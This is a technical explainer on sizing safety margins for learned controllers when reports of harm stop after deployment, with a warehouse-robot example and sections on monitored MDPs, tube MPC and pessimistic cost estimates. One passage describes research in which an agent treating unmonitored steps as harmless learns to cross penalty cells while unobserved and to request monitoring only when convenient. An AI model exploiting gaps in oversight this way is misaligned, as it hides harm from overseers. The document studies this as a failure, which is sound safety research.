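# How Much Safety Margin to Keep When Harm Can No Longer Be Observed After Deployment

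## The problem: acting near a learned limit without reports of harm

A safety margin is the distance a machine keeps from the point where its designers expect harm to begin. Engineers leave a margin because they never know that point exactly. In machine learning, a system often estimates the point from examples of harmful and harmless actions and then acts on the estimate, so the margin has to cover the estimate's error. As long as people keep reporting the harm the system does, operators can tell from the reports when the margin is too thin and widen it. Once the reports stop, operators need another basis for choosing the margin.

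Suppose a warehouse robot carries pallets past racks of glassware. If it passes too close, the rack shakes and glasses crack inside their closed cartons. For the first few months, a supervisor opens the cartons after every run and marks the run as damaging or harmless. The robot learns from these labels that passing closer than about 50 centimetres causes damage. Then the supervisor moves to another site, and nobody opens the cartons any more. The robot's cameras and wheel sensors still work, but if the true limit at some racks is 70 centimetres, the robot can break glass there while keeping to its learned limit and receive no sign of it.

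*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) describes a household version of this case, in which a robot does chores while its owner and some home sensors score its work. If the robot spills water when the owner is out, nobody complains and the floor may dry before anyone returns, but the owner still did not want the spill.

### Cost, cost limit and margin

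Researchers usually describe such a robot with a constrained Markov decision process. It consists of states (where the robot is, what it carries), actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that this rule depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the robot got there. Every step yields a reward, which measures progress on the task, and a cost, which measures harm. In the version that *Safety Modulation* (2025) uses, the cost is 1 when a safety violation occurs. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost stays within a cost limit d. Over H steps:

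maximise E[r₁ + … + r_H] subject to E[c₁ + … + c_H] ≤ d

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) allows for several costs, each with its own limit. These limits apply to costs in the real world, and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) evaluates both totals under the true dynamics, which the agent does not know. A robot that meets the limit in its own simulation may still exceed it on the warehouse floor.

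This definition does not provide a safety margin. The cost typically indicates only whether a collision occurred, so missing an obstacle by two centimetres has the same zero cost as missing it by two metres. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) concludes that, in obstacle avoidance, the constraint accounts for clearance only if the designer builds it into the cost, and that a policy that satisfies the limit for obstacles of one size has no guaranteed clearance when the obstacles are larger.

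The designer therefore has to add a margin to the learned safety boundary, which is the model's estimate, fitted to past data, of where acceptable states or actions end. In the warehouse, this boundary lies 0.5 m from the rack. The margin is the extra distance the robot keeps on the safe side of it, so a margin of 0.2 m means driving 0.7 m from the rack. Other boundaries are expressed in other quantities, such as a predicted cost or a probability of damage.

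The learned boundary can be wrong because the supervisor labelled too few runs, or because none of those runs passed a certain kind of rack. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, call this epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and which more data would reduce. More labels would not remove noise in the world, since the same pass at the same distance may crack a glass one day and not the next. The 2025 preprint of the same paper (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) illustrates the difference with dice. Someone who does not know whether the dice are fair has epistemic uncertainty about the probabilities, which is different from not knowing the next roll. For the warehouse robot, epistemic uncertainty about harm stops shrinking when the supervisor leaves, because further driving adds no labels.

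The boundary can also be right for the racks in the robot's training data but wrong for the racks it encounters later. Distribution shift is any difference between the situations in the training data and those in use. A new supplier with taller cartons would cause it, and so would the robot itself if it started taking routes it seldom took under supervision.

Many statistical guarantees rule out distribution shift by assuming exchangeability. Old and new runs are exchangeable if shuffling them together would leave their joint probability distribution unchanged. Independent runs under fixed conditions are exchangeable. Once the taller cartons arrive, the runs are no longer exchangeable, because the taller cartons appear only in the later runs.

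### What stops when the supervisor leaves

Harm feedback is a signal, received after an action, that indicates whether the action violated a safety constraint. Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning assumes that this signal is available during training. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the offline form of the problem, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of past runs with a reward and a cost recorded at every step. Assuming a cost label for every step is often optimistic. Data collected without safety instruments have no cost labels, and having experts label every step afterwards is too much work at scale, according to *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026). Its method uses one label per run, which records whether a safety monitor stopped the run, and spreads that label over the steps as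 estimated costs. The learned boundary may therefore rest on rather little evidence even before the robot starts working unsupervised.

If the robot still receives reports of harm after deployment, it can correct a margin that starts out too thin. If one run in twenty does damage, the chance of a hundred runs without a report is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. A hundred runs without a report are therefore good evidence that the damage rate is below one in twenty, and a handful of reports is a reason to drive further out.

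When nobody checks the cartons, the record shows no damage, however much occurs. The robot still observes its camera images, its own actions, the state that follows each action, the absence of a supervisor, and perhaps whether the pallet arrived on time. It also has the old labels, and it can compute how far a new image lies from its training images or how much several models trained on the same labels disagree about that image. People who monitor deployed models without labels use much the same information. But this information doesn't include the condition of the goods in the carton, which is the only direct evidence of a thin margin.

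### Rewards that exist but stay hidden

Parisi and colleagues formalized this situation as the monitored Markov decision process. They treat harm as negative reward, but the same construction works when harm is measured separately from reward. The environment produces a reward at every step, and a monitor either passes it on to the agent or returns a blank, written ⊥. The monitor has its own states (the owner is home or away, a sensor is on or off), and the agent can sometimes influence them, for instance by requesting supervision, which carries a negative reward. The agent tries to maximize the sum of the true rewards, including those it never sees, plus any positive or negative reward from the monitor itself.

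The monitor is modeled separately from the environment because it changes what the agent observes but not how good or bad an action is. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who leaves. The rewards stop arriving, but the task has not changed, since the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present.

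An agent that treats a blank, a step with no reported reward, as "no harm done" can learn a harmful policy. Parisi and colleagues show this with three places, A, B and C. Moving from B to A earns −10 and moving back earns +2; moving from B to C earns −1 and moving back earns +1. The best policy goes between B and C and breaks even. But an agent that counts blanks as zero can go to A unmonitored, ask for monitoring on the way back, and record +2 for a round trip that actually earned −8. Parisi and colleagues also ran experiments on a grid of nine cells, some of which carried a penalty of −10. With blanks set to zero, the learning algorithm settled on policies that crossed the penalty cells unobserved in all 100 repetitions. Discarding the blank steps also failed, because the resulting agent could find its way only while monitored. Filling in the blanks with a model of the reward, fitted to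 the monitored steps, worked.

That remedy requires that the agent can revisit every situation, that the monitor is truthful whenever it reports, and that every reward is observable at least some of the time. If some rewards are never observable, the agent may be unable to tell which of several possible worlds it is in. Parisi and colleagues call a problem solvable if a single policy is optimal in all the worlds the agent cannot tell apart, and unsolvable otherwise. In the extreme unsolvable case, which they call hopeless, every reward is hidden and any policy might be optimal.

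Kazemipour and colleagues state that a single reward that can never be observed makes a problem unsolvable. Under the original definition, that holds only if the hidden reward could change which policy is best, but a hidden reward that concerns damage usually could. The warehouse robot's period without supervision, taken alone, would therefore be unsolvable with respect to damage. The labels from training help somewhat because they rule out many worlds, such as one in which a pass at two metres breaks glass. They still leave worlds in which the limit is a little nearer or further out than the robot's estimate. Parisi and colleagues left this case, training with a monitor and then acting without one, to later work. Mohammedalamen and Bowling have since found, with a simulated plant-watering robot, that carrying a reward model over in this way can succeed and can also fail badly.

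### Two worlds with the same records

Suppose that damage begins at 0.5 m in world A and at 0.7 m in world B, that the supervisor's labels fit both, and that the worlds are otherwise identical. The robot chooses each action from its record so far, and the world returns a next state. Starting from state s₁, the probability of a whole record is a product:

P(record) = π(a₁ | s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | s₁, a₁, s₂) · P(s₃ | s₂, a₂) · …

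The factors written π describe the robot's program, which is the same in both worlds. Those written P describe how the robot and its surroundings move, which is also the same in both. Cost does not appear in any of the factors. Every possible record is therefore as probable in world A as in world B, whatever program the robot runs and however long it runs. In Bayesian terms the likelihood ratio is 1, so after a million runs the odds between the two worlds are still what they were on the supervisor's last day. A margin of 0.1 m, which puts the robot at 0.6 m, is ample in world A but breaks glass in world B, and the robot cannot determine from data collected during use which world it is in.

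Harm may leave traces that the robot can observe. Cracked glass may rattle, or a rack that shakes too much may show up on camera. If so, the two worlds differ in something visible, and the argument no longer applies to them. But the robot can use the rattle only if somebody has established that rattling goes with breakage. That knowledge has to come from labels or from an assumption made before deployment, and it too can go out of date unnoticed.

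Reporting alone is also not enough. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) treats reward as part of what the agent observes, for rewards that take finitely many values. It states that two models that differ only in reward can then be told apart if and only if the policy that collects the data visits a situation where they differ. A robot that always stayed a metre from the racks would learn nothing about the region between 0.5 and 0.7 m, even if the supervisor opened every carton.

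An estimate stays the same if no observation can contradict it. In *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024) describe a corridor with a small coin at the near end and a large one at the far end. The agent sees what a coin is worth only after pressing a button, which carries a penalty. An agent that starts with equally high estimates for both coins takes the near one without seeing its value. Its estimate doesn't change, so it goes back to the near coin every time.

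One response is to assume the worst about whatever stays hidden. An agent with a minimax policy acts as well as it can in the most harmful world that fits its observations. Kazemipour and colleagues illustrate this with a choice of three paths. One leads to a snake, another leads to gold bars, and the third leads either to a snake or to a treasure worth more than the gold, but the agent can never observe which. The minimax agent takes the gold, even if the treasure is there. They also tested the idea on a grid in which some cells had rewards that no monitor ever revealed. Their algorithm assigned these cells the lowest possible reward and learned to go around them. An earlier algorithm by three of the same researchers kept entering them because it never revised its random initial values. The test favored pessimism, though, because the hidden rewards really were −10, the lowest value possible.

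Unrestricted worst-case reasoning is useless for the warehouse robot. A finite set of labels can't rule out that every untested combination of rack, load and distance does damage, and if that were true, the robot should stay parked. Someone has to rule out some possibilities by assumption before the robot can move.

### What a standard deviation buys

The size of the margin can depend heavily on which worlds the assumption rules out. Let e be the error of the learned boundary, positive when harm begins further from the rack than the robot estimates. Suppose that e has mean zero and standard deviation σ = 0.1 m, and that the operator accepts a violation rate of α = 1%, called the risk tolerance. The robot drives exactly at its margin m, so it does damage when e is larger than m.

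If the errors follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), 1% of them lie more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. The margin is 2.33 × 0.1 m, or 0.23 m.

If the operator trusts the mean and the standard deviation but not the bell shape, the tool is Cantelli's inequality, which holds for every distribution with that mean and variance:

P(e ≥ kσ) ≤ 1 / (1 + k²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.01 gives k² = 99, so k is 9.95 and the margin is almost exactly 1 m. This Cantelli margin keeps a robot 0.8 m wide out of a 3 m aisle with racks on both sides and a learned boundary of 0.5 m, although the robot could pass through comfortably with the Gaussian margin.

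Both figures are correct. The larger one is larger because it allows for distributions that the smaller one excludes, and some of those are ordinary. Suppose that at 84% of the racks the learned boundary is about 4 cm too cautious, while at the other 16%, where the loads are top-heavy, harm begins about 23 cm further out than the robot's estimate. The error still has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 m. But a robot with a margin just under 0.23 m does damage at nearly one rack in six, when its operator had accepted one in a hundred.

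Cantelli's inequality requires the true standard deviation, which the operator has to estimate from the labelled runs. If those runs happened to miss the top-heavy racks, the estimate and the margin are both too small. The inequality also requires the mean error to stay at zero. If taller cartons push the limit out by 0.1 m everywhere, the violation rate under the Gaussian margin rises from 1% to about 9%. Under the one-metre margin, the rate after the same change is still guaranteed to be no more than about 1.2%.

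The meaning of "1%" depends on whether the error varies from rack to rack. If it does, the robot causes damage at about one rack in a hundred. If a single error affects the whole warehouse, for example because the supervisor misjudged what counted as damage, there is a 1% chance that the robot breaks glass wherever it drives at its margin, for as long as it stays in service.

Reports of harm would let the operator check the estimated shape, spread and average of the errors within weeks. Without them, the operator is left with the estimates from the supervisor's last day, and if those are wrong, the margin may be too small or too large.

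Researchers disagree about which beliefs the margin should be based on, and have proposed four approaches. One is to prove a bound on the model's error and tighten the constraint by that amount. Another is to raise the predicted harm wherever the model is uncertain, and have the agent optimise against the raised figure. A third is to measure how unfamiliar a situation is compared with the training data, and have the agent keep further from the limit, or switch to a cautious fallback policy, as unfamiliarity grows. The fourth is calibration, which involves holding back some of the labelled data, ranking the model's errors on it, and setting the threshold that keeps violations within the risk tolerance, provided that new cases are exchangeable with the held-back ones.

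## Tightening the limit by a known error bound

If a robot can't find out that its margin is too thin, the natural choice is a margin that never needs correcting, which a proven error bound can provide. If an engineer can show that an error never exceeds a certain size, a robot that stays at least that far inside the limit will never cross it, whether or not anyone reports harm. Control engineers have built controllers on this principle for more than twenty years, most often with tube-based model predictive control.

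### A tube around the plan

In model predictive control (MPC), a controller uses a model to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first action, and then plans again from the robot's new state. Nominal MPC treats the model as exact, while robust MPC allows for a set of disturbances the model leaves out, such as wheel slip or a sloping floor. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes a tube-based version of robust MPC, in which the controller surrounds the planned path with a bounded error region and tightens the constraints on the path. The real robot then meets the original constraints under every disturbance in the assumed set.

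For the warehouse robot, the engineer starts by bounding the disturbance. Suppose that nothing can push the robot more than 0.05 m sideways in one step. The engineer then adds a feedback rule that steers the robot back towards its path and halves any existing deviation at each step. If e is the deviation after k steps and w is the new push, then

e(k+1) = 0.5 · e(k) + w(k), with |w(k)| ≤ 0.05 m

A robot that starts on its path can be at most 0.05 m off after one step, 0.075 m after two and 0.0875 m after three. The worst case approaches 0.05 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.1 m and never exceeds it, so the tube extends 0.1 m to either side of the path. Tightening the constraint by that amount means the planner must keep the path at least 0.6 m from the rack, instead of the 0.5 m that the learned boundary alone would allow.

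Without feedback, old deviations never shrink, so the worst case after 20 steps is 20 × 0.05 = 1 m. A robot 0.8 m wide in the middle of a 3 m aisle has 1.1 m of space on each side, and the learned boundary takes up 0.5 m of that. The tube fills the remaining 0.6 m after 12 steps, so the controller cannot plan any further down the aisle.

*Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026) uses the same recursion in its controller for a two-wheeled balancing robot, with a factor of 0.815, so the tube levels off at about 5.4 times its width after the first step. *A Step-by-step Guide on Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a variant in which every new plan starts from the measured state with a tube of zero width, which then grows along the prediction. Designers usually require the plan to end in a terminal set, a region where a simple controller can hold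 the robot within the tightened limits indefinitely. This ensures that a robot with a valid plan now will also have one at the next step.

None of these calculations uses reports of harm. In *Real-Time Model Predictive Control Algorithms for Autonomous Spacecraft Guidance* (2026), engineers compute the tube and the tightened constraints once, before the flight, and the controller then uses the measured state to correct the spacecraft's course. The warehouse robot likewise needs only its own position, which it can still measure.

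The robot can check part of the assumption. If it ends a step 0.08 m from its predicted position, the bound of 0.05 m is wrong, and the operator can widen the tube. Measurements can also justify a narrower tube. In *Adaptive Tube MPC*, Dey and Bhasin (2026) proved for linear systems that a controller can learn the model's unknown parameters while it runs and narrow the tube as the uncertainty shrinks, without violating the constraints.

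But the tube only covers errors in the robot's position. The engineer also has to add a bound on the error of the learned boundary. If that error is at most 0.2 m, the path has to run 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8 m from the rack. Position measurements provide no evidence for the 0.2 m. It would be proven if damage depended only on distance and the supervisor had seen every rack survive a pass at 0.7 m. If the supervisor checked only some of the racks, or if breakage is partly random, the 0.2 m is an assumption.

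### How tubes perform

Tube controllers do well in simulation when disturbances are of the expected size. *Sensitivity-Based Tube NMPC for Cooperative Aerial Structures Under Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) compared a tube controller with a nominal one over 500 simulated runs in which the physical parameters differed from those in the model. The tube controller succeeded in all of them and the nominal controller in 58%.

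*Horizon-Dependent Tube MPC for Spacecraft Rendezvous on Elliptical Orbits* (2026) reports 300 simulated approaches of one spacecraft to another. Under light and medium conditions, a nominal controller with a fixed margin of 100 m violated the safety constraint in every trial. The tube controller met the constraint in 95% of those trials and used about the same fuel. In an extreme stress test, its success rate fell to 3%. A tube provides protection only while the assumptions about the disturbances and the model hold.

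A tube wide enough for the worst case can be too wide for the task. *PA-SaR* (2026) tested three controllers on search-and-rescue runs. The nominal controller completed the task without a collision in 50.2% of runs, a controller with a fixed tube in 34.4%, and one with an adaptive tube in 81.2%. Neither tube controller hit terrain or a victim, but the fixed-tube controller had more collisions with fire than the nominal one. The extra margin itself may have caused some of these collisions. *PA-SaR* suggests, without testing this, that when the cell a robot occupies catches fire, a tube controller may reject a safe escape because a disturbance could push the robot back into that cell.

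### Bounds fitted to data

The main objection to this approach is that nobody knows the bounds, or that the provable ones are too loose to use. In *From Data to Safe Mobile Robot Navigation*, Benders, Köhler and colleagues (2025) cite an earlier quadrotor experiment that demonstrated safety on hardware, but used heuristic margins of over half a metre in addition to the theory. *Learning-based Rigid Tube Model Predictive Control* (2023) notes that worst-case disturbance sets can leave few starting positions from which the controller can find any plan.

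One option is to fit the bounds to data. Benders and colleagues flew a simulated quadrotor along four trajectories, estimated which disturbances best explained the recorded measurements, drew a box around all the estimates, and computed a tube from the box. The resulting tightening was "overly conservative", so they measured the tube's constants directly from further simulated flights. With those constants, the quadrotor stayed inside its tube and avoided the obstacle.

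This guarantee is weaker than the one the theory offers. A box around past disturbances covers a gust only if a similar one occurred during the test flights. One of the constants also came from comparing the estimated state with the true state, which only the simulator provides. Benders and colleagues acknowledge that on a real robot the engineer would have to use the more conservative value.

Compton, Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Tube MPC*, tested a similar approach on a hopping robot called ARCHER. They simulated 409,600 trajectories of 20 seconds each and trained a neural network to predict a tube wide enough for 90% of the tracking errors. The tube's width varies with the planned motion because the robot follows a slow path more closely than a fast one. The controller replanned ten times a second on the real robot. In one of the two trials they show, ARCHER crossed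 open ground at full speed, slowed almost to a standstill in a tight gap, and sped up again on the other side.

In a separate comparison on a narrow gap, a fixed tube sized for speeds of up to 0.2 m/s left the robot no path through. The robot took about 40 seconds with a speed limit of 0.04 m/s and a correspondingly smaller fixed tube, and about 20 seconds with the learned tube. Compton and colleagues set the fixed tubes at the 90% level too, partly because a true worst-case bound is hard to compute. So the experiment supports tubes that adapt to the motion, but none of the tubes tested was a proven bound. By design, the learned tube may be too narrow up to a tenth of the time, and two trials are too few to show how often the real robot leaves it.

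Another option is to give up protection against the worst case. In stochastic MPC, the engineer chooses an acceptable violation rate and tightens the constraints only as far as that rate requires. The method in *A Stochastic Tube-Based MPC Framework with Hard Input Constraints* (2026), for example, computes the tightened constraints from the noise covariance and a chosen violation level. The operator has to know whether the rate applies to each step or to the whole run. If the robot has a 1% chance of a violation at each step, independently of the others, the chance of at least one violation in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The tightening also depends on the assumed noise distribution, as the Gaussian margin did. Calibration on held-back data avoids that particular assumption.

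For errors in the robot's motion, these replies are fairly convincing. The engineer can start with a bound that is too loose and tighten it in service, because every step yields another measurement of the disturbance. *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC* (2025) does this by learning the disturbance set online. To tighten a bound on harm in the same way, the engineer needs reports of harm.

### Tightening a cost limit

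Many learned agents have no distance to keep from a rack. They have a cost limit, and the equivalent of a tube is to train them to a stricter limit, d − ε, where ε covers the error in predicted cost. If the prediction is off by at most σ per step on average, then over H steps

expected real cost ≤ expected predicted cost + σH

so ε has to be at least σH. An error of 0.01 per step looks negligible, but over 1,000 steps it requires a margin of 10 units of cost. If the limit is 25, that is 40% of the budget.

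The errors add up here because no feedback corrects them, which is also why the tube grew to a metre. A robot that sees it has drifted off its path can steer back. An agent that has caused more harm than it predicted could compensate by being more careful for the rest of the run, but only if it learned of the harm.

Su, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use this condition in a safety theorem. Their agent is a sequence model that imitates recorded runs and receives the remaining cost budget as an input. They discard runs that went over the limit and relabel the others as if each had started with the full budget. The theorem requires that σH be smaller than a margin δ, and it states that the total cost then stays within the limit with probability at least

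1 − exp( −(δ − σH)² / (2HC²) )

where C is the largest possible cost of a single step.

The proof does not quite establish this. The planned cost can come within δ/2 of the limit, and the error can be as large as δ, so the proof shows only that the total stays below the limit plus δ/2. Even if the formula held, its guarantee would be weak over long runs. With C = 1, H = 1,000 and σH = 10, a margin of 20 guarantees only about a 5% probability of compliance. Guaranteeing 99% would require a margin of about 106, more than four times the limit of 25. The proof also assumes that the agent subtracts the actual cost of each step from its remaining budget. Without harm feedback, the agent could subtract only its predicted costs, which may be wrong.

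In practice the method did much better than these figures suggest, keeping within the limit on 35 of 38 benchmark tasks. Su and colleagues also tested plain tightening by training an older sequence-model agent with budgets of 70% to 100% of the real limit. On a task called CarCircle, cutting the budget from 100% to 70% lowered the cost from 90% to 61% of the limit, with almost no loss of reward. On a driving task called mediummean, the agent's behaviour hardly depended on its budget, and the same cut only lowered the cost from 192% to 185% of the limit. Without reports of harm, an operator could not tell from the budget alone which case applied.

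### When no policy meets the tightened limit

Suppose the cost limit is 25, the error bound is 10, and the safest available policy has a predicted cost of 18. The tightened limit is 15, so no available policy meets it. The safest policy may well be acceptable, since its predicted cost is 7 below the real limit. But given the error bound, its true cost could be as high as 28, so the engineer can't prove that the policy is acceptable.

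*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) uses the Slater margin, which is the largest slack that any policy can achieve on all the constraints at once. If the prediction of 18 is right, the Slater margin here is 7, and tightening the limit by more than 7 leaves no policy that meets it. Shorter runs don't help if the limit shrinks in proportion, because the predicted cost and the error bound shrink with it. More labels could bring the error bound below 7, but the engineer has to collect them before the supervisor leaves. A finer bound might also help. SPiDR, for instance, adds more to the predicted cost where its models disagree, instead of adding the same amount for every policy.

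Control engineers face the same problem and often soften the constraint with slack variables, which let the plan cross the tightened limit but add a penalty for doing so. *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator* sets the penalty weight at 10,000, and *Tube-based robust nonlinear model predictive control of anaerobic co-digestion* (2026) tests slack variables in a controller for a biogas process. Slack variables keep the controller running when the tightened problem has no solution, but the proof no longer covers a plan that uses them. Because the controller computes the slack, the operator can at least log how often it is used without needing any report of harm.

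### Margins that shrink while costs are observed

Recent theory on online learning shows that a safety margin can start wide and narrow over time. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) studies an agent that observes its costs in every episode, a run of fixed length. The agent's margin after t episodes is proportional to t^(−1/6), up to a logarithmic factor. The paper proves that the total violation stays nearly constant as the number of episodes grows, even when episodes under the limit don't offset those over it.

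Under this schedule, halving the margin takes about 64 times as many episodes. The early margins may also exceed the Slater margin, and the proof allows for the largest possible violation in those episodes. In their experiments, Zuo and colleagues multiplied the margin by 10⁻⁵ because the theoretical value was too conservative. Violations stayed close to zero, which is encouraging for the algorithm, but the experiments did not test the theorem's margin.

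The margin can shrink safely because each episode adds cost observations, which reduce the error the margin must cover. Suppose the reports stop after 1,000 episodes. Ignoring the logarithmic factor, the margin is then 32% of its starting value, and it should stay there. If the agent kept following the schedule, the margin would fall to 10% after a million episodes, even though the agent would have no more cost data than it had after the first thousand.

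Zuo and colleagues also prove that, with a suitable fixed margin, the agent's policy satisfies every constraint exactly after enough observed training episodes. An operator could then deploy that policy without further reports, as long as the costs and the environment stay as they were in training.

Zuo and Stradi analyse a different kind of caution, for an agent that starts with a policy known to be safe. At the start of each episode the agent chooses at random between the safe policy and a new one, with probabilities that keep the expected cost within the limit. Suppose the limit is 25, the safe policy costs at most 18, and the new policy costs at most 32 according to the data so far. The agent must then use the safe policy with probability

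(32 − 25) / (32 − 18) = 0.5

If further observations lower the upper bound on the new policy's cost to 26, this probability falls to one in eight.

That upper bound combines two uncertainties, one about how often the new policy leads to each situation and one about how much harm occurs there. After the supervisor leaves, the robot can still reduce the first by watching its own movements, but it can't reduce the second. The bound may therefore level off well above 26. In that case, the robot has to keep using the safe policy more often than necessary, even if the new policy's actual harm would be only 20.

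## Overestimating cost where models disagree

Tightening the cost limit by a fixed amount allows for the same error everywhere. Suppose the limit is 25 and a robot can choose between two routes. The familiar route has a predicted cost of 18, with an error of at most 1. The unfamiliar route has a predicted cost of 14, with an error of at most 12. An error bound that holds for both routes has to be 12, which lowers the limit to 13 and rules out both. If the engineer instead adds each route's own error bound to its predicted cost, the totals are 19 and 26. The robot can then take the familiar route, which is safe under the original limit of 25.

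This is the reason to use a pessimistic cost estimate, which the designer deliberately raises where the model is uncertain. It steers the agent away from places where the prediction could be badly wrong and barely restricts it where the prediction is good. The designer has to estimate the size of the error without knowing the true cost. Many methods do this by building several models and using how much their predictions disagree as a measure of uncertainty.

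An early method raised its risk estimates without measuring uncertainty. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2021, first released in 2020) trained a safety critic, a network that predicts how likely an action is to end in catastrophic failure. Their training objective pushes the prediction up for actions the current policy would choose and down for actions already recorded, so the critic overestimates the risk of whatever the agent has not yet tried. If an action's predicted risk exceeds a threshold, the agent draws another. In simulation, this cut catastrophic failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. But neither the critic nor the threshold can adjust once failures are no longer reported, because the critic learns from a signal that reports each failure and the threshold depends on how often the agent failed in the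 previous round of training.

### Training in simulators that differ

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for training an agent without harm feedback from the real world. The agent trains only in simulation, where every collision is visible and harmless, and has to meet the cost limit the first time it runs on a real robot. Engineers usually prepare for the difference between simulation and reality with domain randomization, which means training the agent in many simulators at once, each with slightly different friction, mass or motor strength. The agent then keeps its average cost over these simulators within the limit.

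That average can be too low. The *SPiDR* paper gives an example in which every simulator underestimates the probability of reaching a costly state by 0.1. In simulation, the probability is 0.6 for one action and 0.5 for the other, but in reality it is 0.7 and 0.6. The agent also earns its reward in the costly state, so if the limit allows a probability of 0.6, it learns to take the riskier action and exceeds the limit in the real world.

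To correct for this, As and colleagues prove a bound on the real cost:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γL / (1 − γ) · average model gap

The model gap is the distance between the next states a simulator predicts and those that really follow. Formally, it is a Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the simulated outcomes would have to shift to match the real ones. The average covers the situations the policy visits in simulation. L is the most that future cost can change when the state shifts by one unit. The discount factor γ, a number just below 1, gives later steps less weight. With γ = 0.99, γ / (1 − γ) is 99, so a small gap at each step can require a large allowance.

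Nobody can compute the gap without real data, so SPiDR uses a substitute. At every training step, it passes the agent's state and action to n further simulators and computes the variance v of the next states they predict, summed over all coordinates. The agent then trains on a raised cost:

raised cost = cost + λv

The weight λ sets how pessimistic the estimate is. Suppose four simulators with different floor friction predict how far along the aisle the warehouse robot will be after its next step. For a slow pass they give 0.99, 1.00, 1.00 and 1.01 m, so the variance v is 0.00005. For a fast turn they give 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2 m, so v is 0.02. If λ is 10, the slow pass adds 0.0005 to the cost and the fast turn adds 0.2. The fast turn's spread is 20 times as large, but its penalty is 400 times as large because variance grows with the square of the spread.

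### What the proof covers

As and colleagues prove that a policy that keeps the raised cost within the limit in simulation also keeps the real cost within it. But this theorem applies to a penalty computed from the true worst-case gap, and the algorithm uses λv instead. A separate theorem connects the two. With high probability,

largest gap ≤ C₁v + C₂ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n

where C₁ to C₄ do not depend on the real system's behaviour except through ε. The last two terms shrink as the number of simulators grows. The term with ε does not. It bounds how far the real world lies from the average of the simulators, and adding more simulators of the same kind leaves it unchanged. The theorem also requires the predicted next states to vary by some minimum amount, since simulators that all predict the same point have zero variance however wrong they are.

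Given that minimum, v never reaches zero, so a large enough λ also covers the ε term. The required λ depends on ε, which an engineer can assume but can measure only on the real system. The proof also assumes that some policy meets the limit under the raised cost. If none does, the engineer has the same problem as with a tightened limit that no policy can meet.

### Results on a race car and a walking robot

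The real-world tests compared SPiDR with plain domain randomization on two machines. One was a small remote-controlled race car that had to get past obstacles to reach a goal, and its cost grew with its kinetic energy on impact. Over five trials per policy, plain domain randomization far exceeded the cost limit, although it had met the limit in simulation. SPiDR stayed within the limit and also did better at the task, because it drove more slowly and so did not overshoot the goal.

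The other machine was the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot that had to follow speed commands. It incurred a cost whenever a joint entered the outermost 25% of its range. Ten trials per policy gave the same pattern, and so did a repetition with a different learning algorithm. Five or ten trials are enough to show a large difference in average cost, but not to detect a rare accident.

SPiDR completed all its Go1 trials without a fall. RAMU, an earlier method that also allows for model error, followed the commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest. But RAMU trained in a single standard simulator without randomization, which As and colleagues think is the main reason it fell, so this comparison is weak evidence about the two kinds of pessimism. On four standard simulated tasks, the two methods performed about equally well.

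On the race car, As and colleagues also compared SPiDR directly with constraint tightening. They trained agents without the penalty but with stricter cost limits, one of them zero. The stricter limits lowered the real cost, but not enough to meet the real limit, partly because the learning algorithm failed to find a policy that satisfied the limit of zero. The result still supports raising the cost selectively, since SPiDR met the real limit and reached the goal.

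In six simulated tasks where the test conditions differed from the training conditions, SPiDR kept the cost within the limit every time and plain domain randomization never did. Widening the randomization did not bring the plain method within the limit on the simulated race car, even when the range of one throttle parameter grew from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. As and colleagues also varied the number of simulators used for SPiDR's penalty from 1 to 128 on three tasks, and with eight or more the cost stayed within the limit on all three. Using up to 32 simulators added little to the training time.

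### Choosing the weight

To choose λ, As and colleagues first record the typical size of v in simulation. They pick a range of values of λ for which the penalty is about as large as the cost. On the real robot, they start at the top of this range and lower λ until the real cost comes close to the limit. For the race car, they compared values from 45 to 65, and 45 satisfied the limit while producing good driving.

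Lowering λ in this way requires harm feedback, so an operator without it has to stay at the starting value. As and colleagues argue that if this value is large enough, the first deployment is already safe and real data only improve performance. This is correct, but whether the value is large enough depends on the real gap, and an operator cannot tell from the training simulators that λ is too small. In one of the six simulated tasks, a walking humanoid, the penalty only just covered the difference between training and test cost. If it had fallen slightly short, an operator with no cost reports would not have noticed.

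The operator could choose λ while the supervisor is still opening cartons. This weight should carry over to new places better than a fixed distance, because the penalty grows wherever the simulators disagree. It can still be too small if the new places contain a larger error that the simulators don't reflect.

### Models that disagree about harm

SPiDR's simulators differ in how things move, but they all use the same cost function, which the proof assumes is correct. If that function sets the limit at 0.5 m from the rack but glass breaks at 0.7 m, differences in wheel slip between the simulators will not reveal the error. Covering it requires models that differ in their cost functions.

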